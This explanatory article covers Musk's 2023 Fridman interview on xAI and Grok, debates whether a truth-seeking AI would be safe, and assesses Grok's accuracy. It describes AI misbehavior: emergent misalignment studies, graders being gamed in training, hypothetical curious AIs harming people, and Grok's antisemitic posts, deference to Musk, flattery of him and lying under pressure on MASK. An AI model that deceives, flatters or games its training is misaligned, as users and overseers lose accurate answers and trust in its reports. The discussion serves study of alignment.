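# Elon Musk's 2023 interview with Lex Fridman on xAI, Grok and truth-seeking AI

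## What did Musk say about AI in the interview?

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla, the rocket company SpaceX and the social network X, formerly Twitter. On 9 November 2023 he made his fourth appearance on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview show, in episode 400. Six days earlier his AI company, xAI, had announced its first chatbot, Grok, and Fridman had it open during the conversation.

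Four of the twenty chapters listed on the Lex Fridman Podcast's page for *#400* are about xAI, computing power, AI regulation and open-source AI. Together they take up about 31 minutes of a video that runs for about two hours and sixteen minutes. The first 34 minutes or so are about war, Israel, Ukraine and China, and later chapters cover aliens, God, the video game Diablo 4, the 2024 US election and Musk's private life.

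A human transcriber produced the Lex Fridman Podcast's official *Transcript for Elon Musk*, which carries a warning that it may contain errors. Its timestamps follow the video. The times below are for the podcast audio, where each passage comes about ten minutes and eighteen seconds later because the introduction is longer.

### xAI and Grok in November 2023

Musk announced xAI in July 2023 and introduced its team on 14 July in a public audio discussion on Twitter Spaces. The company's stated mission is to understand the universe. Grok is the name of both its chatbot and the family of large language models behind it. A large language model is a program that learns from text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It can write and answer questions by making that prediction repeatedly. What it learns is stored as a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone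 who has the weights can run the model.

xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), dated 3 November, described an early test version. A small team had first trained a prototype, Grok-0, with 33 billion parameters, then spent two months improving it into Grok-1. A limited number of users in the United States could try Grok-1, and others could join a waiting list. Unlike rival chatbots, xAI said, Grok could draw on posts on X as they appeared, and it would answer "spicy questions" that most others refused. Mollman (2023), reporting for *Fortune* that weekend, presented the launch as Musk's challenge to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Musk had helped found OpenAI in 2015 but by then regarded it as effectively controlled by Microsoft.

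Grok users could choose between a regular mode and a "fun mode". When Fridman brought up fun mode, Musk cheerfully took the blame for it. Companies often change a chatbot's manner with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message.

xAI published Grok-1's scores on four standard tests and one school examination. Its main comparison was with GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT. GPT-4 was OpenAI's stronger model at the time.

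| Test | Content | Grok-1 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | School mathematics word problems | 62.9% | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 73.0% | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 63.2% | 48.1% | 67% |
| MATH | Harder school mathematics | 23.9% | 23.5% | 42.5% |
| Hungarian school-leaving exam, May 2023 | Mathematics, marked by hand | 59% | 41% | 68% |

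Grok-1 beat GPT-3.5 on every test, by a wide margin in programming and by less than half a point on MATH. xAI wrote that Grok-1 had surpassed every other model in its computing class, including Inflection AI's Inflection-1, but the two tied on GSM8k at 62.9%. The four standard tests are on the web, so a model may have been trained on the answers. The Hungarian exam was a useful check because it came out after xAI had collected its training data.

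Musk told Fridman that xAI had trained Grok on 8,000 Nvidia A100 data-centre chips and would more than double its computing power every couple of months for the next several months (1:33:46). The figure of 8,000 seems to conflict with a passage in xAI's announcement about synchronising "tens of thousands of GPUs for months on end". xAI may have been describing large training runs in general, since it also wrote there that its next model would need tens of thousands of chips.

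SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued the combined firm at $1.25 trillion (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). xAI became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026), and in October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI (Chu, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, 2026).

### The AI passages, in order

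Fridman turned to xAI at 44:15. Musk said Grok was modeled on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic science-fiction novel, which he considers a work of philosophy in disguise (45:05). He drew from it what he called a "philosophy of curiosity". He said nobody knows the meaning of life, but people will better understand which questions to ask if consciousness, "digital and biological", grows in scope and scale.

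Musk then said that other language models were unreliable on engineering because they hallucinate, or present false statements as fact, and did so most on the difficult questions where it mattered most (46:17). He wanted Grok, beneath its humour, "to adhere to the truth of the universe as closely as possible". Fridman said that this was tricky, and Musk agreed. Some error would always remain, so the aim was to be as truthful as possible "with acknowledged error" and to be confidently wrong as seldom as possible (47:20). On other occasions Musk has called an AI with this as its main aim a truth-seeking AI.

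Musk said that an AI that cannot work out new physics has not equalled humans, because humans have done it (48:56). He also said that any conclusion has to be checked against the world: "Physics is the law, everything else is a recommendation" (50:19). Fridman suggested that a model that got physics right would also deserve more trust on politics. Musk did not address this and instead described a different weakness of language models, which is that small errors build up as the model predicts one token after another, until the text stops making sense (50:46). He proposed that the model look at its answer as a whole and revise it, as an author revises a book.

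Discussing intelligence and consciousness at the end of the chapter, Musk doubted that thought and emotion are only atoms bumping into one another and guessed that science is "probably missing some really big things" (53:08).

About twenty minutes later, while discussing dystopias, the two men tried out Grok. Fridman asked it about a drug called soma, expecting an answer about Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1:15:12). Grok instead described a real muscle relaxant of that name, accurately enough, and added at the end that the universe is probably a computer simulation. After Fridman corrected it, Grok summarized the drug's role in the novel. Musk read parts of the summary aloud and was delighted with it.

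Fridman asked about efficiency in training (1:20:59). Musk said that useful computation per watt would matter however much power people had. He said chips were already in short supply, and predicted a shortage of step-down voltage transformers in about a year and of electricity in about two years (1:22:27). He expected electric transport and heating to add far more demand for electricity than AI in the short term, and said he had urged utilities to build more power plants and buy batteries.

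Fridman next asked how to keep the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from becoming a race. AGI is an AI at least as capable as a human across most mental work, though definitions vary. Musk replied that he had pushed for regulatory oversight for over a decade, and proposed an objective third party, "like a referee", that could look into what the leading companies were doing and raise concerns publicly, even without enforcement powers (1:27:00). He spent most of the rest of the chapter complaining about the regulators of his rocket launches.

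Musk said he generally favoured open-sourcing AI, perhaps with a delay of six months or so (1:35:11). He called himself the prime mover behind the founding of OpenAI, which he traced to a quarrel over AI safety with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. He said he had provided all of OpenAI's early funding, over $40 million, and complained that a nonprofit meant to be open source had become "closed source for maximum profit" (1:37:06). He also asked what there was to open in a language model, saying that the code is short and that a company would be releasing a giant file of numbers, the weights. In his view, most of the software work is separating good training data from bad (1:38:58).

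In the chapter on X's algorithm, Musk said he wanted AI to choose every post that X recommends from accounts a user does not follow, replacing the mostly hand-written rules then in use. He thought such a system would come to know people better than most of their friends do (1:46:26).

Fridman had also asked Grok what Musk had been wrong about, and he read out the answer (1:58). Musk objected to two items about disputes in which juries had found in his favour, and he blamed Grok's reliance on the conventional press. He wanted xAI to add the court decisions to the training data (2:03:44). But he accepted the criticism that he had been far too optimistic about Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, and described himself as "pathologically optimistic on schedule" (2:04:56).

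The last substantial discussion of AI was about Tesla. Its driving software learns from video, and Musk said that this approach and language models were "both headed towards AGI" (2:16:37). He thought Tesla's approach was more efficient because the car's computer has to run on about 100 watts. He estimated that the thinking part of a human brain uses less than ten watts, and said a person can still write a much better novel than a ten-megawatt cluster of chips. He said AI's progress had come from brute force, and he expected later models to be smaller and need much less power (2:17:31).

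### Two claims that are not in the transcript

Musk argued that a maximally truth-seeking AI is the safest kind in xAI's July 2023 launch talk, four months before this interview. He reasoned that an AI trying to understand the universe would find humanity too interesting to do without. People often link the claim with the Fridman interview, but he did not make it there. The argument concerns alignment, the problem of choosing aims that are good for people and making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend. It matters most for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

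Musk gave Fridman a practical reason for wanting truthful answers from AI. Engineers can use an AI's answers to invent new technology only if the underlying physics is right; otherwise, he said, the inventions are "simply wishful thinking" (47:20). When AI safety came up about forty minutes later, he proposed the referee and did not connect it with truthfulness.

Some of the confusion may come from a later episode. Musk returned to Fridman's podcast in 2024 for episode 438, and Muskwiki, a third-party collection of notes on his interviews, lists a warning against training an AI away from truth-seeking as one of the episode's themes.

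Musk gave no date for AGI in the transcript. He came closest when he said that Tesla's software and language models were headed towards it, and that nobody could run AGI on a PC in a basement, "at least not yet" (1:33:46). He did give dates for hardware, including "maybe a year" until Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, could thread a needle by sight (2:22:09), but immediately added that he was optimistic about time. On 29 November 2023, twenty days after the interview, he forecast at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit that AGI was less than three years away.

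## Would an AI built to seek the truth be safe?

In April 2023, Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he planned a chatbot called "TruthGPT". He argued that an AI trying to understand humanity would be less likely to destroy it (Fortune, 2023). In xAI's launch talk on 14 July, he expanded this argument into three claims, about curiosity, morality and lying, any of which could be right even if the others are wrong.

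### Musk's argument

Musk's best-known claim is that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He thought that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than people.

Musk also wanted to avoid programming a moral code into an AI because he thought the code could flip into its opposite. He called this the Waluigi problem, after the Nintendo character who is Luigi's nasty double. He said physics has no opposite to flip into. According to a machine transcript on Readwise, he thought an AI that keeps to "hardcore reality" cannot be inverted. On matters of opinion, it could explain what follows from each belief.

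Musk also claimed that teaching an AI to lie is very dangerous. His example was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which had orders to take a crew to a monolith and not to tell them about it. In Musk's reading, HAL satisfied both orders by deciding to kill the crew and deliver their bodies.

Musk has kept to these views. In episode 438 of the Lex Fridman Podcast (August 2024), Fridman asked how to build AGI without hurting humanity. Musk said the most important thing was "adherence to truth", and he told the HAL story again. On 20 October 2026 he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that his two main principles were truth and curiosity. In an edited translation published by the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he warns that training a model to accept two contradictory statements as true would drive it mad.

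Much more now depends on whether Musk is right that a truth-seeking AI would be safe. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a July interview with *The Economist*, he said people were unlikely to be in control in ten years. If so, nobody will be able to correct a superintelligence whose curiosity leads it to cause harm.

### Would a curious AI keep humanity?

Three days after the launch talk, the blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He liked the idea of an AI that wants to understand the universe, but did not think its curiosity would keep people safe. He pointed out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies seldom benefits the flies.

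Musk compared humanity with Mars and the asteroids, and humanity is surely more interesting than either. But a superintelligence could rearrange matter, so humanity would also have to be more interesting than anything the AI could put in its place. Alexander asked whether people are more interesting than intelligent lizards, and whether they still would be after a thousand years of study. An AI might also be curious about different things from people. Alexander imagined one that found fingerprints the most complex thing about people and grew a trillion fingers in vats.

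Fading interest is a problem even if studying humanity at first yields far more knowledge than anything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it yields 100 units of knowledge in the first year and half as much in each year after that. Another use of the same resources, say a giant particle accelerator, yields a steady 10 units a year. In the fourth year, studying humanity still yields 12.5 units, so the AI leaves humanity alone. In the fifth year, it would yield only 6.25, so an AI that cares only about knowledge switches to the accelerator.

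Reducing the resources humanity needs only delays the point at which the accelerator would yield more from them. If humanity needed a hundredth as much, the accelerator would gain only 0.1 units a year by taking those resources, but humanity's own yield falls below that in year eleven.

The best reply is that people keep doing new things in art, science and politics. These don't run out as a fixed list of facts does, so the yield might level off instead of halving forever. In the original example, humanity is safe if the yield levels off above 10. But nobody knows where it would level off, and humanity would have to yield more than the best alternative a superintelligence can think of, which may be much better than any that people can think of.

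Even an AI that never lost interest in people would not need to treat them well. Alexander suggested it might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer, as a control group. Or it might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then run simulations instead of keeping the rest.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with present methods would kill everyone. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, they write that happy, healthy and free people "are not a particularly efficient use of resources" for pursuing and producing truths. People eat, sleep and spend most of their lives on things other than seeking truth. An AI pursuing proofs or measurements could probably get more of them by using the same energy to run computers and instruments.

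Musk described a gentler outcome to Isaacson, in which a superintelligence treats people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them. But reserves exist largely because some people care about chimpanzees for their own sake, and people who mainly wanted knowledge from chimpanzees often kept them in laboratories.

### Can truthfulness be inverted?

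The Waluigi problem takes its name from Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect* (2023). Nardo argued that training a language model to have a good trait makes it easier to draw out the exact opposite, because a model that represents the trait precisely only has to reverse it. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, doubted that this happens much. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard not to praise Hitler, and he had never seen it start doing so. The examples people offered him were mostly thought experiments or contrived prompts.

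*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues, 2025) describes another way a model can become broadly harmful. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not warn the user. When they asked the new model selected open questions unrelated to code, it gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no harmful answers.

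OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reported the same effect in models trained on wrong advice in subjects such as health. The paper linked the change to a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters in the model's original training text. Training on a few hundred good examples reversed it.

These results show that a little narrow training can bring out a harmful character in a well-behaved model. Alexander's test could not have detected this, because he talked to ChatGPT without retraining it. The results do not confirm Nardo's theory that the Waluigi problem follows from training on good answers, because the harm here came from training on bad ones.

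A model trained for truth would be vulnerable to the same problem. Statements about physics can be reversed, even though Musk is right that physics itself has no opposite. If a model can correctly answer 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions and something reverses its replies, it will get those 95 wrong. A model that is more accurate about physics can therefore mislead more reliably. The model that Betley and colleagues retrained also did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Alexander made a similar point about curiosity, arguing that if goals can flip, a maximally curious AI could come to prefer dull moon dust to interesting cities.

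Knowing physics also isn't enough to decide what to do. An AI with no false beliefs could use the same chemistry to make medicines or poisons.

### Does lying make an AI dangerous?

Musk's warning about lying has better support than his other two claims, though the support does not come from HAL, which is fictional. In the emergent misalignment experiments, training a model to mislead its users made it behave worse in unrelated ways. In one control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer-security class. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly harmful, so deceiving the user seems to have mattered more than the insecure code.

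Honesty also makes an AI easier to oversee. Developers test a model before release, ask it to explain what it did, and read the reasoning it writes as it works. They learn much less from these checks if the model has learned to hide things. An honest AI could tell them that it had broken a rule or that a test was faulty, and they could fix the problem. They would still need the power to act on what it told them, because an honest AI could announce a plan to dismantle a city for its research and then carry it out.

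Musk's phrase "truth-seeking" conflates honesty with curiosity. An honest AI does not assert what it believes to be false, while a curious AI seeks more knowledge. Oversight requires honesty, but everything Alexander feared comes from curiosity. If HAL had cared only about truth, it would not have lied to the crew, but it would have had no particular reason to keep them alive.

In episode 438 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Musk said that if developers made diversity an AI's fundamental aim, a very powerful AI might execute people who did not fit the requirement, because it would do "whatever it takes". His plan for a truth-seeking AI carries the same risk, because truth is also a single aim that an AI could pursue just as ruthlessly. Fridman remarked that almost any objective has unintended consequences unless its designers are very careful, and Musk agreed.

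### Can training produce the right goal?

All of this assumes that developers can choose an AI's goals, which they cannot yet do reliably. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a developer has the model try many answers or actions, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. The scores depend on the model's behavior, and many different goals would produce the same behavior in training, so the developer cannot tell from the scores which of those goals the model has learned.

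Alexander gave the example of an AI that earns rewards for acting curious. It uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test. But its real goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could reach perfect knowledge by destroying the solar system, since there would be nothing left to be uncertain about. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would make the world more complicated.

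An AI trained to tell the truth may even score higher if it learns to say what its graders believe instead. Suppose people grade a model's answers to 100 questions and are wrong on five of them. A model that always tells the truth scores 95, but one that says whatever the graders believe scores 100, so training favors the second model.

xAI's team had a partial answer to this. One of its members said in the launch talk, according to Readwise, that computers can check a mathematical proof automatically, and that xAI hoped to extend such checks to fuzzier subjects. This is a real advantage of truth over goodness as something to train for, because a proof or an experiment can show that the graders were wrong. But it only helps developers to reward correct answers. What the AI will do with its knowledge once it can act on its own is a separate matter.

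In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training an AI to seek truth does not make it robustly care about truth, and cite Grok's public failures as a sign that nobody knows how to give an AI an exact goal. Alexander acknowledged that this is as much a problem for other companies as for xAI, and took it as a reason to work first on AIs that follow orders. If Musk told an obedient AI to be curious and it began dissecting people, he could order it to stop, whereas an AI whose basic aim was curiosity would have no reason to listen.

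Obedience has its own danger, because it gives power to whoever issues the orders. Alexander appreciated that Musk did not want to be the one giving orders. Musk did want an off switch for robots, and he said in the launch talk that Optimus would need a local, hard-coded cutoff that no update from the internet could change.

### Truth with other values, or without goals

A defender of Musk could say that truth need not be an AI's only value. Alexander himself thought understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it was not the whole plan. An AI that also had to respect people's consent could not keep them in tanks, however much it might learn from doing so.

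Musk has moved some way in this direction. In an interview for *Tablet* magazine's podcast on 1 December 2026, translated by Huxiu (虎嗅网, *马斯克最新访谈*, 2026), he suggested that an AI could aim to maximize humanity's overall freedom of action. That goal would probably rule out the tanks, but it might not protect everyone, since overall freedom can rise while some people lose theirs. It is also a moral value that somebody has to define and put into the machine. Musk had hoped to avoid this in 2023, when he objected that programming morality means asking whose morality to use.

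Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would keep the search for truth but remove the AI's goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. This is close to Musk's "truth with acknowledged error". But the system would not act on the world to learn more, so it would have no reason to seek a particle accelerator, and it would have no preference about whether its predictions came true. They suggest it could help with research and act as a safeguard on other AIs by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high.

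This is the most promising version of truth-seeking AI, because most of Alexander's objections concern what a curious AI would do. Developers would still have to work out how to train such a system and how to check that it had no hidden goals. Someone could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some aim and carrying out its answers. Companies will be tempted to do this, since customers pay for AI that gets things done.

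### The outside referee

The referee Musk proposed in his 2023 interview with Lex Fridman does not depend on getting an AI's goals right. Musk brought up Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google and warned about AI, and asked who would voice the concerns now that Hinton was gone.

Musk's experience with regulators at Tesla and SpaceX suggests why a referee without enforcement powers might still be useful. In the launch talk, he said the benefit of dealing with regulators came from having to think a problem through to justify a decision to them. He said they had seldom made his products safer by pointing out specific changes. He also thought a delay of six months or a year in reaching AGI would be no great loss, and probably worthwhile if it made AGI safe.

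By 2026 Musk wanted competitors to do much of this work. In the *Economist* interview he recommended that the leading companies hold calls every week or two and give rivals early access to their models. *马斯克最新访谈*, by 赵 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports him saying that government officials lack the technical background to judge whether a model is fit for release. He again proposed pre-release checks between rivals in October, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* (2026). Rivals have the expertise and a motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to delay a competitor's product, or to go easy on it if they expect the same in return.

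Something closer to the original referee may soon exist. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before those standards are ready.

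The auditors will be no better than the developers at inferring an AI's goals from its behavior, but they could find out which tests a company had run and whether it had acted on the results. Musk's referee could have done the same. The commitments are voluntary, so a bad audit would not by itself stop a release, but Musk had not asked for enforcement powers. He had asked for an objective third party, and an auditor paid by the company it examines has a reason to be lenient. He wanted the referee to have only the power to speak publicly, which an auditor who reports only to the client would lack.

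## Has Grok been truthful?

Musk told Fridman that the way to make a model truthful was to choose its training data carefully and have it reason from physics and logic, check its conclusions against reality and revise each draft as a whole.

### How small errors add up

The small errors that worried Musk can compound over a long chain of reasoning. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and a single wrong step ruins the result, its chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Over 500 steps, the chance is below 1%. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made much the same argument in 2023.

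The calculation assumes that errors stay in the answer. If the model instead rereads its work and fixes nine errors in ten, each step fails only 0.1% of the time, and 100 steps come out right about 90% of the time. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and its rivals soon built, work roughly like this. They write out their reasoning at length before they answer, test intermediate results, and start again when something does not fit. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) indicates that Grok is now one of them. Musk's idea of revising a draft fairly described where the field was heading.

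Errors can also share a cause, which makes rereading much less useful. A model that has learned a false claim may repeat it in every draft, and a draft can be consistent and still be wrong. To catch such errors, the model needs outside evidence, and someone has to decide which evidence to accept.

### The cave diver and "funding secured"

When Grok listed Musk's mistakes for Fridman, he disputed two of them, and court records exist for both.

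Grok said that Musk had paid a settlement to a British cave diver. Musk correctly answered that he had won in court. The diver, Vernon Unsworth, had helped rescue 12 boys and their football coach from a cave in Thailand in 2018. He belittled Musk's effort to help as a "PR stunt", and Musk called him a "pedo guy" on Twitter. Unsworth sued for defamation, and his lawyer suggested $190 million in damages. A federal jury found for Musk on 6 December 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Musk did not defame cave diver with 'pedo guy' tweet, jury finds* (2019).

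Musk blamed Grok's reliance on the conventional press, but the press had reported this verdict correctly. Grok's claim of a settlement looks more like an ordinary hallucination. Rich defendants often settle such cases, so a program that predicts likely text could easily invent a settlement. Grok may also have mixed up two disputes, since Musk did pay $20 million in 2018 to settle a US Securities and Exchange Commission case over his "funding secured" tweet.

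Grok could fairly have listed the tweet about Unsworth as a mistake while reporting that Musk won the defamation case, because the verdict did not make the insult true or wise. One juror, Carl Shusterman, said it was unclear whether the tweet was about Unsworth, because Musk had not named him (Claims Journal's *Elon Musk Beats Back Defamation Lawsuit Over Insulting Tweet* (2019)). Musk himself argued that he had not meant the words literally, and he had apologised for them.

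The second item was Musk's August 2018 tweet that he was considering taking Tesla private and had "funding secured". The deal never happened, and shareholders sued. Grok criticised the tweet, and Musk told Fridman that the funding had been secured. But before the trial, Judge Edward Chen ruled that the tweet was false and that Musk had been at least reckless in posting it, and he told the jury to take both as given. The jury still cleared Musk in two hours, as Bloomberg Government's *'Teflon' Elon Wins Again as Jury Rejects Tweet Fraud Claims* (2023) reported.

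The jury could do this because securities fraud requires more than a false statement. The shareholders also had to prove that the statement was material, meaning it would matter to a reasonable investor. Moreno (2023), in *Tesla Investors Can't Reverse Verdict In Musk Tweet Suit*, reported Chen's conclusion that the jury had substantial evidence for finding the false tweets immaterial. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the verdict in *In re Tesla, Inc., Securities Litigation* (2024), noting testimony about a "handshake deal" and about a rise in Tesla's share price after Musk published a blog post on 13 August. Neither court withdrew the finding that the tweet was false.

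Musk's remedy of adding the court decisions to Grok's training data would have helped with the cave diver. It would have supported Grok's criticism of "funding secured" only if xAI included Chen's ruling as well as the verdict. In 2026 another jury found that two of Musk's tweets about his purchase of Twitter were false, but the judge later set aside its finding on one of them, so a model trained on the verdict alone would get that case wrong too.

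An experiment can show that everyone at a company is wrong about physics, but settling a dispute about a person's conduct requires someone to choose the sources and decide how much each one proves. At xAI, that person works for Musk. In this exchange, Grok's answers were about Musk, who also judged whether they were right and, as the owner, could have them changed. He judged only one of the two answers correctly, but proposed the same correction for both.

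### What went wrong in 2025

Grok's first widely reported failure was a factual error about the 2024 US presidential election. It wrongly told users that the deadline for changing the ballot had passed in several states. Five states wrote to Musk about the false information in August 2024 (AFP's *X's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, US officials say* (2024)). xAI later had Grok direct people with election questions to an official website. Most of Grok's failures in 2025 instead involved instructions that xAI, or someone working there, had given it.

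In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the line, and co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without approval.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about other things. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, made early that morning, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). According to a company statement quoted by IT-Online, the change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, stop employees changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due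 to an 'unauthorized modification'*). xAI did not disclose who made the change or its exact wording, as DeepLearning.AI noted in *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

The worst episode came in July, after Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media". PolitiFact reported that over the 4 July weekend, xAI added instructions to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also attached the name "Cindy Steinberg" to the wrong person. CBS News found that Grok admitted this error several times but kept using the name, sometimes later in the same conversation.

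xAI's explanation was that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back old instructions that changed how Grok handled users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then disabled the bot for a time, deleted the old code, reworked the system around it and said it would publish the new prompt (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). One of the instructions it blamed told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison looked for this text in the history of the prompts that xAI had published since May and could not find it. Willison suggested that xAI publish each new prompt automatically. Outsiders can check a company's instructions only if the published set is complete.

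Musk also wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*). He meant the training data, which he had told Fridman required most of the work.

xAI had released Grok 4 on 9 July, and Musk billed it as "maximally truth-seeking". Within days, users noticed that when they asked its opinion on a contested subject, such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. xAI said that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and had therefore looked for what its company or Musk thought. The company changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.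 Nobody had to order this behavior. The model knew who made it and drew its own conclusion about whose views mattered.

In November 2025, Grok told users that Musk was among the greatest minds in history and fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk said that people had manipulated Grok with "adversarial prompting", and many of the posts disappeared. Some users had tried to get absurd answers, but others had only asked for simple comparisons.

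### Grok against its rivals

These episodes show how badly Grok could fail, but not how often it is wrong in ordinary use. Researchers measure that by giving many models the same questions.

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked each tool for the headline, publisher, date and web address. Grok 3 got 94% of its answers wrong, the worst result of the eight. Perplexity, the best, got 37% wrong. The test covers only tracing a text to its source, but Grok usually gave an answer when it should have reported that it could not identify the source.

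Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this tendency directly with AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. In the first results, in November 2025, Grok 4 answered about 40% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. But its hallucination rate was 64%, against about 48% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which answered slightly fewer questions correctly and declined to guess more often. Musk had told Fridman he wanted Grok to be confidently wrong as rarely as possible, and Claude did better by that standard.

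Grok then improved greatly. In March 2026 Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of about 22% for Grok 4.20, the lowest it had recorded. This is the best evidence that xAI has made progress towards Musk's stated aim, although Grok 4.20 trailed the leading models in overall ability.

A model can also make statements that contradict its own beliefs. The MASK benchmark, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in March 2025, uses neutral questions to establish a model's beliefs. It then puts the model under pressure, for example by having it write publicity for a client with something to hide, and counts a lie when the model contradicts those beliefs. Grok 2 lied in about 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 27%. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, was an adviser to xAI, so hostility to the company is unlikely to explain Grok's result. xAI later ran the test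 itself and reported 43% for Grok 4 and 49% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1. xAI may have set up the test differently, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but they suggest that Grok 4.1 was no more honest under pressure than Grok 4.

Grok did better on politics than its reputation would suggest. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge how 24 models answered 30 political questions. The participants saw most of the models as leaning left. They rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and xAI's second, though many of Musk's critics would have guessed the opposite. Later that year, Anthropic gave several models pairs of requests from opposing political sides and checked whether each side got equally good help. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95% for Claude Opus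 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic used its own model as the grader, but Anthropic had no motive to favor a competitor.

An average over many political questions can hide a strong bias on a few, and questions about Musk himself are the obvious ones to test separately. The results also describe Grok only as it was on the day of the test, and the May 2025 episode showed that one edit to a prompt can quickly change its answers.

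### Checking facts on X

Grok's accuracy matters most on X, where people tag it under a post and ask whether the post is true. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that users mainly want information or verification from it. X's other system for correcting posts is Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes, and X displays the ones that raters with differing views find helpful.

Grok responds to far more posts than Community Notes does, and far faster. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check. Of these, 84.4% had received no Community Note of any kind, and only 968 displayed one. Grok's median reply took 59 seconds. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, and only 55 posts had a note on display before anyone asked Grok. Grok can also confirm that a post is true. Volunteers had written 2,981 Community Notes vouching for posts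 in the sample, but X's scoring rules keep such notes from appearing.

*@Grok Is This True?*, by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, examined about 1.67 million requests for fact-checks that users sent to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts that professional fact-checkers had also checked, Grok's ratings agreed with the professionals' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The professionals agreed with one another only 64% of the time, about ten points more often than Grok agreed with them. When the researchers gave Grok the same posts directly, outside X, it agreed with the professionals about as often as they agreed with one another. The weakness therefore seems to lie largely in the version that answers on X, which is the one most people see and was at the center of the May and July episodes.

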